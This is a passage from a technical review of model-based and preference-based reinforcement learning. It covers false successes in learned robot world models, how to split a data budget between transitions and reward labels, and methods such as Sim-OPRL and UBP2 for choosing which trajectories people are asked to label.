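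GRPO can also cancel the discount. If only one of eight attempts earns a reward, its advantage is 2.47 whether that reward is 1 or 0.7, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion. Discounting a lone false success among real failures, where a discount is most needed, therefore has no effect unless it reduces the reward to zero. The discount does help when a group contains several successes. If two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1, each has an advantage of 1.62. Discounting one of them to 0.7 lowers its advantage to 1.21 and raises the other's to 1.96.

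On the Spatial, Goal and Object suites, HaWMPO averaged 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for Chen and colleagues' reproduction of WoVR without retraining and 48.7% for the initial policy. HaWMPO's gain over the reproduction came mainly from Spatial, where it scored 77.2% against 69.2%. It also scored higher on Object, 52.2% against 49.6%, but the reproduction had reached 54.2% earlier in training. HaWMPO scored lower on Goal, 61.6% against 64.0%.

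Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to a weak discount, since raising α from 0.3 to 1 brought Goal up to 66.2%. They report choosing α separately for each suite in one passage, but elsewhere they report fixing it at 0.3, which matches the Goal result in the main comparison. Choosing α by success in the simulator would require real trials, as with the penalty weights discussed earlier.

The reproduction of WoVR is a weak baseline. It reached 49.6% on Object, while WoVR without retraining reached at least 76% in Jiang and colleagues' ablation. The missing retraining therefore cannot explain the gap, although the reproduction's limit of 200 training steps might. Tests on a real robot don't settle whether HaWMPO outperforms WoVR either, because they included only 20 trials per task and method. Over two tasks, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, WoVR in 29 and the initial policy in 27.

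### Pessimism without accuracy

A learned simulator can produce fewer false successes by predicting failure more often. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell actions that work from actions that do not. They altered the movements in successful demonstrations from a chosen point on, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object early, and ran the altered movements in the LIBERO simulator to see which failed.

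The main test used Cosmos Policy, a released model that outputs actions, predicted images and a predicted value, so the world model also predicts how good the outcome is. On the Goal suite, Cosmos Policy gave 79% of 484 verified failures a value above 0.5. The 0.5 cut-off is not a calibrated probability of success, but the average values were also nearly equal, at 0.601 for the failed movements and 0.603 for the successful originals.

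Xu and colleagues repaired the model by training it on altered movements with verified outcomes (242 failures and 580 successes) alongside the official data. The table compares this with the same amount of training on the official data alone. A false alarm is a successful attempt with a value of 0.5 or less. The last column gives the chance that a random success has a higher value than a random failure.

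| Suite and training | Failures above 0.5 | False alarms | Success ranked above failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, official data only | 79.6% | 31.0% | 50% |
| Goal, repaired | 30.2% | 38.0% | 74% |
| LIBERO-10, official data only | 2.5% | 99.1% | 48% |
| LIBERO-10, repaired | 2.5% | 99.4% | 49% |

On Goal, the repair made the model more pessimistic and more accurate. If successes and failures were equally common, the share of attempts scoring above the cut-off that really succeed would rise from 46% to 67%. The table shows the best of four repaired models, and in the other three, between 38% and 43% of failures still scored above 0.5.

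On LIBERO-10, a suite of long tasks, the repaired model was extremely pessimistic on average but inaccurate. It scored almost no successes or failures above the 0.5 cut-off. Only 11 of the 690 attempts passed, and nine of those were failures. A policy trained to reach that cut-off would mostly learn movements that fail.

Xu and colleagues also tried labelling every altered movement as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. On new attempts, 58% of failures then scored above 0.5. The average gap in value between successes and failures was 0.103, compared with 0.003 for official data alone and 0.282 with accurate labels. Indiscriminate pessimism therefore helped a little, but much less than accurate labels. On the failures used in training, 10% scored above 0.5, compared with 17% with accurate labels. Counting only false successes on those attempts would therefore have favoured the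 worse model, even though its average value for successful movements had fallen to 0.147.

The kind of failure mattered too. With equal numbers of failures and equal training time, failures from the policy's own attempts produced a value gap of 0.014, compared with 0.124 for altered demonstrations. An altered demonstration begins with the same movements as a successful one, which may help the model learn which change caused the failure. But the two sets of failures differed in type and timing, which could also explain the result.

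The repair improved the predicted values more than the predicted images. Among failures caused by tilting the wrist, the share with a predicted value above 0.5 fell from 94% to 24%, but the share whose predicted image was closer to the successful outcome than to the failed one fell only from 100% to 82%. After the repair, the value output gave low values to many movements whose predicted images still resembled success, so a separate reward model that scored only those images could still overrate the movements.

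A test on a physical robot arm separates errors in the predicted videos from errors in the automatic measure of success. Human raters watched predicted videos of 15 failing movements. Most raters thought that eight of the videos showed a success before the repair, and that none did after it. The automatic measure, which is based on image distance, counted 13 successes before the repair and six after it. The repair improved the videos, but the automatic measure overstated the number of false successes both times.

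Better predictions did not lead to better control. Choosing among several candidate actions by predicted value brought no statistically significant benefit. On RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, one version of the repair lowered success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. The same network also outputs the robot's actions, so training it on failures can teach it to imitate them. When Xu and colleagues stopped training its action outputs on failed attempts, success rose from 17 to 20 of 30 for opening the drawer and from 23 to 30 of 30 for closing a cupboard's double doors.

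### Replaying imagined actions

The most direct check on the whole loop is to take actions the policy chose in imagination and run them in the true environment. GroundedDream did this at three points during training on a bowl-placement task, with 512 trajectories each time. It compared the imagined rewards with the simulator's outcomes using macro-F1, which weights the identification of successes and failures equally and is 100% for perfect agreement. At the start of training, macro-F1 was 63% for the ordinary video model and 70% for the one GroundedDream had aligned with recorded trajectories.

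The classifier's macro-F1 on simulator footage works out to about 93%. This is only roughly comparable with the replay result, because the simulator footage covered ten tasks and the replays covered one. Still, a gap of at least 23 points suggests that most of the wrong rewards came from the generated video or its effect on the classifier, not from mistakes the classifier would make on real footage.

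Agreement, measured by macro-F1, rose during training, reaching 80% for the ordinary video model and 86% for the aligned one after 50 rounds. This is encouraging, because agreement should have fallen if the policy had increasingly exploited the simulator. But macro-F1 combines false successes and false failures, so it could have risen even if false successes did not become rarer.

The size of the overestimate also varied by situation. One policy turned on a stove in 42% of simulator trials, while the ordinary video model estimated 58% and the aligned one 50%. Another policy succeeded at placing a bowl in 68% of trials from familiar starting positions, which the ordinary model underestimated at 60%. With the bowl outside the range covered by the training data, the policy failed all 25 trials, but the ordinary model predicted nine successes and the aligned one predicted one. Subtracting a fixed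 margin would not correct these estimates, because the margin has to grow as the policy moves away from the data.

Training in an overoptimistic simulator can still improve a policy. In 200 real-robot trials per policy across four tasks, the initial policy succeeded 31% of the time. Training in the ordinary video model raised this to 39%, and training in the aligned one raised it to 51%. GRPO can work even if the simulator somewhat overestimates the overall success rate, as long as the imagined rewards favour better attempts within each group often enough.

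Rollback's check for false rewards, described earlier, was narrower because it replayed only actions the robot had already taken. During training, Rollback's search spends more time on branches with high imagined success, so it is more likely to find movements that the video model or the reward model overrates. Running the search's chosen movements on the real robot would be a harder test.

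## Dividing the data budget between transitions and reward labels

Every form of pessimism gives up some value where the models are uncertain, and more data would reduce that loss. A designer with a limited budget can buy more recorded transitions, which improve the dynamics model, or more reward labels, which improve the reward model. The best split depends on how much each model's error harms the policy, how quickly more data reduces that error, and what each kind of data costs.

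### The best ratio

Timor and colleagues derive the split that minimizes their bound on the error in a policy's value, which adds a multiple of the largest reward error ρ to a multiple of the largest dynamics error d. They assume that both errors follow power laws,

d = A × N_T^(−α) and ρ = B × N_R^(−β),

where N_T is the number of transitions and N_R the number of reward samples. A reward sample here is a numerical score for one action in one state, not a preference label. If a transition costs p_T and a reward sample costs p_R, the best ratio is

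N_T/N_R = (α/β) × m × (p_R/p_T) × (d/ρ), where m = γL_r(1 + L_π)/(1 − γk).

The multiplier m compares the harm from a unit of dynamics error with the harm from a unit of reward error. As before, k is the factor by which each step multiplies the gap between imagined and real trajectories. Here d and ρ are the errors at the best split, so the designer still has to solve for the two sample sizes.

The formula follows from making the last unit of money equally useful in both places. Adding 1% more transitions lowers the dynamics error by about α%, and adding 1% more reward samples lowers the reward error by about β%. The gains per unit of cost are equal when

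spending on transitions / spending on reward samples = (α × m × d) / (β × ρ).

A large error therefore deserves money only if more data would reduce it.

Timor and colleagues measured the exponents by training networks on up to 200,000 samples from an artificial environment with 12 state variables. Doubling the data nearly halved the squared reward error (β = 0.96) but cut the squared dynamics error by only 7% (α = 0.11). They note that the reward model predicts one number, while the dynamics model has to predict a whole state.

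The bound uses errors rather than squared errors, so a numerical case can take square roots of the fitted curves, which gives d = 0.58 × N_T^(−0.055) and ρ = 9.5 × N_R^(−0.48). Suppose the budget would buy 100,000 transitions, a reward sample costs as much as ten transitions, γ is 0.99, k is 0.5 and L_r(1 + L_π) is 1. The first row of the table shows the best split, and each later row changes one assumption:

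| Case | Transitions | Reward samples | Transitions per reward sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 34,500 | 6,550 | 5.3 |
| Reward samples cost the same as transitions | 56,100 | 43,900 | 1.3 |
| Shorter horizon (γ = 0.9) | 31,200 | 6,880 | 4.5 |
| Less self-correcting dynamics (k = 0.9) | 63,900 | 3,610 | 17.7 |

Consistent with the theorem, the optimal ratio shifts towards reward samples when they are cheaper or the horizon is shorter. In the starting case, dynamics error accounts for 82% of the bound, but transitions get only 35% of the money because buying more of them barely lowers the bound. The exact split matters little near the optimum. Spending half the money on each kind of data raises the bound by less than 1%, while spending 90% on transitions raises it by 22%.

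### How well the formula predicts

Timor and colleagues checked the formula on problems where they could compute the best ratio. When they replaced the Lipschitz constants with the measured effect of each model's error on value, the prediction was typically within about 6% in 18 problems with curved value functions. It was exact in 30 problems with linear value functions, but that follows from the algebra. With the Lipschitz constants themselves, the formula called for too many transitions per reward sample on all 30 linear-quadratic control problems, typically by a factor of 1,968.

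The results support the form of the rule, but a designer who uses worst-case constants could waste nearly the whole budget on transitions. Measuring the actual effects is hard because it requires the true dynamics and reward. A designer could instead measure how much a policy's value varies across ensemble members, although this would miss errors that all members share. The exponents also need to be measured for each problem, since both were close to 1 on the control problems but differed ninefold in the artificial environment.

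Coverage also limits offline data, because more records from the same source do not reduce the error on actions that never appear in them. Often the designer cannot collect more transitions at all. For example, a hospital's past records are fixed, but it can still ask its clinicians for more judgements.

### Noise averages out and bias does not

Cheap reward labels tend to be less accurate, and whether this matters depends on the kind of inaccuracy. Timor and colleagues analyse REINFORCE, a basic training method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them. If each observed reward contains independent noise that averages zero, the expected update to the policy stays correct. The noise adds at most

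σ²HW² / [K(1 − γ)²]

to the variance of the update. Here σ² is the variance of the noise, H the number of steps, K the number of trajectories, and W a measure of how sharply the action probabilities respond to the policy's parameters. Doubling the number of trajectories halves this extra variance.

If labelling a trajectory costs c, a fixed budget pays for K = budget/c trajectories, and the extra variance from label noise is proportional to c × σ²(c), where σ²(c) is the noise variance of a label at that price. Hiring two independent annotators per trajectory instead of one doubles c and halves σ², so the extra variance stays the same. If the annotators share some noise that more spending can't remove, the cheapest labels minimize the extra variance. Including the variance that would exist even with perfect rewards favours cheap labels further, because it also falls with more trajectories.

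A systematic error b(s, a) in the rewards shifts the expected policy update by the gradient of the error's expected total, and averaging over more trajectories does not remove this shift. Suppose a single trajectory's update has a variance of 100 and the squared shift is 1. The mean squared error is then 2 with 100 trajectories and 1.01 with 10,000, and it never falls below 1. The reward error is harmless only if its expected total is the same for every policy, as when every step of a fixed-length task scores 0.2 too high.

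The theorem's favorable result about noise applies less well to training in imagination. It assumes fresh noise at every observation, but a fitted reward model repeats the same error every time a trajectory reaches the same state. Noise in a small set of labels therefore becomes bias in the reward model, which can be reduced by collecting more labels but not by generating more imagined trajectories.

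### Choosing which trajectories to compare

With the transitions fixed, the designer can still choose which comparisons to pay for. OPRL, an earlier method by Shin and colleagues, asks people to compare recorded trajectories, picked either at random or because the reward models disagree about them. Sim-OPRL, the method of Pace and colleagues, asks about trajectories that the dynamics model generates. It works as follows:

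1. Train five dynamics models on different random samples of the records, and use the largest disagreement between them as the dynamics uncertainty.
2. Train five reward models in the same way on the labels collected so far.
3. For each reward model, find the policy that maximizes its predicted reward minus a penalty for dynamics uncertainty. These are the policies that could still turn out to be best.
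4. Generate trajectories with these policies, and ask for a label on the pair whose winner the reward models disagree about most.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label budget runs out, then train the final policy with penalties for both uncertainties.

The method thus requests labels where the reward is uncertain, but avoids cases where the dynamics are uncertain. A label can settle a disagreement about reward, but it can't show what a drug does in patients who never received it. The final policy will avoid those cases anyway, so labeling them would waste money.

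### Why reward coverage drops out of the bound

Leaving out constants and logarithms, Pace and colleagues bound the loss relative to the best policy by

H r_max C_P √(1/n) + κC_R √(1/N) for recorded trajectories, and

H r_max C_P √(1/n) + κ√(1/N) for simulated ones,

where n is the number of recorded transitions and N the number of labels. The other symbols are those of the worst-case bounds given earlier, except that C_R is now a ratio of average uncertainties. It divides the reward models' disagreement on pairs that include a trajectory from the best policy by their disagreement on recorded pairs.

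Simulation removes the ratio because the agent no longer has to apply what it learned about recorded pairs to different ones. If the agent knew the true reward but still had to be pessimistic about the dynamics, it would choose one of the candidates in step 3, as long as the true reward is among the plausible reward models. Step 4 picks the most uncertain pair of candidates for people to label, so pairs involving that policy are at most as uncertain as the labeled pairs. Once the labels have made the chosen pairs predictable, the reward model must be reliable for that policy too.

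In the earlier example with 20 random choices, C_R could reach 1,000, which would multiply the labels needed by a million. Simulated trajectories avoid this increase, but C_P remains because the records must still cover the best policy's transitions. The factor κ also remains.

The proof treats the labels as if they all came from the pair of policies that is most uncertain at the end, but each label came from the pair that was most uncertain when the agent asked for it. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related way of choosing queries, and its bound includes the Eluder dimension, which limits how many queries in a row can each reveal something that earlier ones did not. A complete analysis of Sim-OPRL would probably need a similar factor.

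### Label counts

Pace and colleagues counted the labels each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows PbOP, a method that can run its policies in the true environment:

| Task | OPRL, random pairs | OPRL, uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL | PbOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (five states) | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
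| Four rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The sepsis task simulates patients over 20 steps, with a choice of antibiotics, ventilation and drugs that affect blood pressure. The reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death. Sim-OPRL needed about a third as many labels as OPRL, even though both learned from the same 10,000 recorded episodes.

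In the star task, all recorded trajectories pass through a state with a negative reward, so comparing them reveals little about that state. Simulation can help a lot here because a simulated trajectory can avoid the state and be compared directly with one that passes through it.

On HalfCheetah, Sim-OPRL had a smaller advantage over OPRL with uncertain pairs. With 30 labels and random data, Sim-OPRL scored 49, compared with 47 for uncertain recorded pairs and 17 for random ones. With data from a mixture of medium and expert policies, the scores were 80, 72 and 57, respectively. Most of the gain over random pairs in these tests came from asking about uncertain pairs rather than from simulating them.

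In ablations on the star task, which has only five states, returns fell when Pace and colleagues removed the dynamics penalty from the simulated trajectories, because the agent then used labels on places where its value estimates were unreliable. Returns also fell when the agent picked any two candidate policies instead of the most uncertain pair, and when the final policy ignored uncertainty. The last test removed both uncertainty penalties together, so it does not show which one mattered.

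### How dynamics error raises the price of labels

The two losses in the bound add up, but the cost of fixing one depends on the size of the other. Let ε be the target loss and ε_T the loss from the dynamics, which labels cannot reduce. The reward loss falls as 1/√N, and it has to fit into what is left, ε − ε_T. The number of labels needed therefore grows as

1/(ε − ε_T)².

With a target of 0.3, the counts relative to the second row are:

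| Loss from dynamics | Left for reward loss | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 16 |
| 0.29 | 0.01 | 400 |
| 0.30 or more | nothing | no finite number |

Raising the dynamics loss from 0.1 to 0.2 quadruples the number of labels needed, and raising it to 0.25 quadruples the number again. Poor transition data therefore increases both the policy's loss and the number of labels the designer must collect. When Pace and colleagues shrank the recorded dataset in the star task, the label count rose steeply. On HalfCheetah, better recorded data lowered Sim-OPRL's count from 50 to 30.

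If the designer can also buy transitions, this calculation gives a special case of the earlier spending rule. Both losses are now inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, so both exponents are ½, and spending on each type of data should be proportional to its corresponding loss. Suppose reaching any given loss costs eight times as much with labels as with transitions. The cheapest way to reach a total loss of 0.3 is then a dynamics loss of 0.1 and a reward loss of 0.2, with twice as much money spent on labels as on transitions.

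The last row of the table describes only the guarantee, and actual outcomes can differ. Pace and colleagues construct a case with two actions, worth 0.8 and 0.4, in which not knowing the reward can help. The dynamics model is very unsure about the better action, so a pessimistic agent that knows the true reward values that action at only 0.1 and chooses the other, losing 0.4. A pessimistic agent that knows nothing about the reward values both actions at zero and may pick the better one by luck. Errors in the two models can cancel in this way, but a designer cannot rely on this.

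### Optimism when the agent can explore

PbOP's lower label counts show the value of trying things in the real environment. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, go further and make the agent seek out every kind of uncertainty. Their agent imagines many short sequences of actions and prefers those with a high total of

predicted reward + λ_r × reward uncertainty + λ_d × dynamics uncertainty

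at each step, plus the predicted value of the final state and a bonus for uncertainty about that value. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the real result and plans again. These are the terms that an offline agent subtracts, with the signs reversed.

The agent can be optimistic here because when it tries an overrated movement, it finds out what really happens. It then updates its dynamics model, and people can label what it did. Nabail and colleagues prove that the agent's total loss grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, provided that value-estimation errors do not accumulate too fast. The proof assumes perfect planning and well-calibrated uncertainty, which the neural networks in the experiments may lack.

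On ten Meta-World tasks, UBP2 had an average success rate of 76.1% over the course of training, compared with 62.6% for a version without optimism and about 61% for two methods that use no dynamics model. Removing one component at a time gave:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| No reward bonus | 75.5% |
| No value bonus | 74.3% |
| No dynamics bonus | 69.8% |
| No preference for uncertain, promising pairs when labelling | 69.3% |

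The dynamics bonus, which Sim-OPRL cannot use, helped much more than the reward bonus. Uncertainty about reward still mattered for choosing which pairs to label. The budgets ranged from 500 to 10,000 labels per task, far more than in the Sim-OPRL tests.

Nabail and colleagues also turned the trained agent's bonuses into penalties at test time. The success rate fell from 77.7% to 30.8% for opening a drawer and from 86.2% to 51.0% for pressing a coffee machine's button. They suggest that their uncertainty measure is useful for guiding exploration but measures risk poorly. The agent had tuned the bonus weights for exploration, so the result is evidence against uncalibrated penalties more than against pessimism itself.

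Together, the two methods suggest being optimistic about whatever new data can correct and pessimistic about the rest. New data can correct both models in UBP2, but only the reward model in Sim-OPRL.

### Judging trajectories that could not happen

Sim-OPRL needs someone to judge behaviour that never took place. This helps in medicine because clinicians can label synthetic patients without seeing real records. But the labels in Sim-OPRL's experiments came from the true reward function, which can score any trajectory, even an implausible one. UBP2's labels were also simulated, so neither set of results shows how well people would do the labelling.

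Some false trajectories should cause little trouble. If the dynamics model wrongly predicts that a drug cures a patient, a clinician can still correctly judge that recovery is better than death. That label gives the reward model accurate information about outcomes, and the dynamics penalty has to handle the error about the drug. People do seem to judge what they see, as the raters did in the robot-arm test described earlier.

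The label is harder to interpret when the clinician doubts the cure, because they may then mark the other trajectory as better based on what the drug usually does. The reward model would learn to give the recovered state, or the drug itself, a lower score. The clinician's doubt about the dynamics would then lower the estimated reward, and the dynamics penalty might count the same doubt again.

Impossible states are a worse problem than impossible changes between states. The sepsis simulation describes patients with 1,440 possible combinations of variables, so a model restricted to them can generate impossible changes but not impossible patients. A video model, however, can show a cup that is both in the gripper and on the table. People have no settled preference about such a scene, and two raters may disagree because they focus on different parts of it.

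*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater by two numbers, which help separate these problems. One measures how deliberately the rater chooses, and the other measures how closely the rater's idea of the reward matches the true reward. Confusing trajectories probably make choices less deliberate, which adds noise that more labels can average out. But if they also lead raters to misread the scene in the same way, more labels will not correct that shared error.

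One remedy is to let raters answer "this could not happen" instead of forcing them to choose. This would keep their doubts about the dynamics out of the reward model and give an offline agent evidence against its dynamics model that the recorded data cannot provide. It could also expose errors shared by the whole ensemble, if raters notice them.

The alternative is to collect preference labels only on real behaviour. OPRIDE selects pairs of recorded trajectories on which its value estimates disagree most, and reports strong results on Meta-World with as few as ten labels. It then lowers the discount factor wherever the value estimates vary widely. This is pessimistic if rewards are never negative, as its theory assumes, but it would raise the value of a bad state whose future rewards are negative. Preference labels don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so the designer has to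 set it before relying on a lower discount factor for pessimism.
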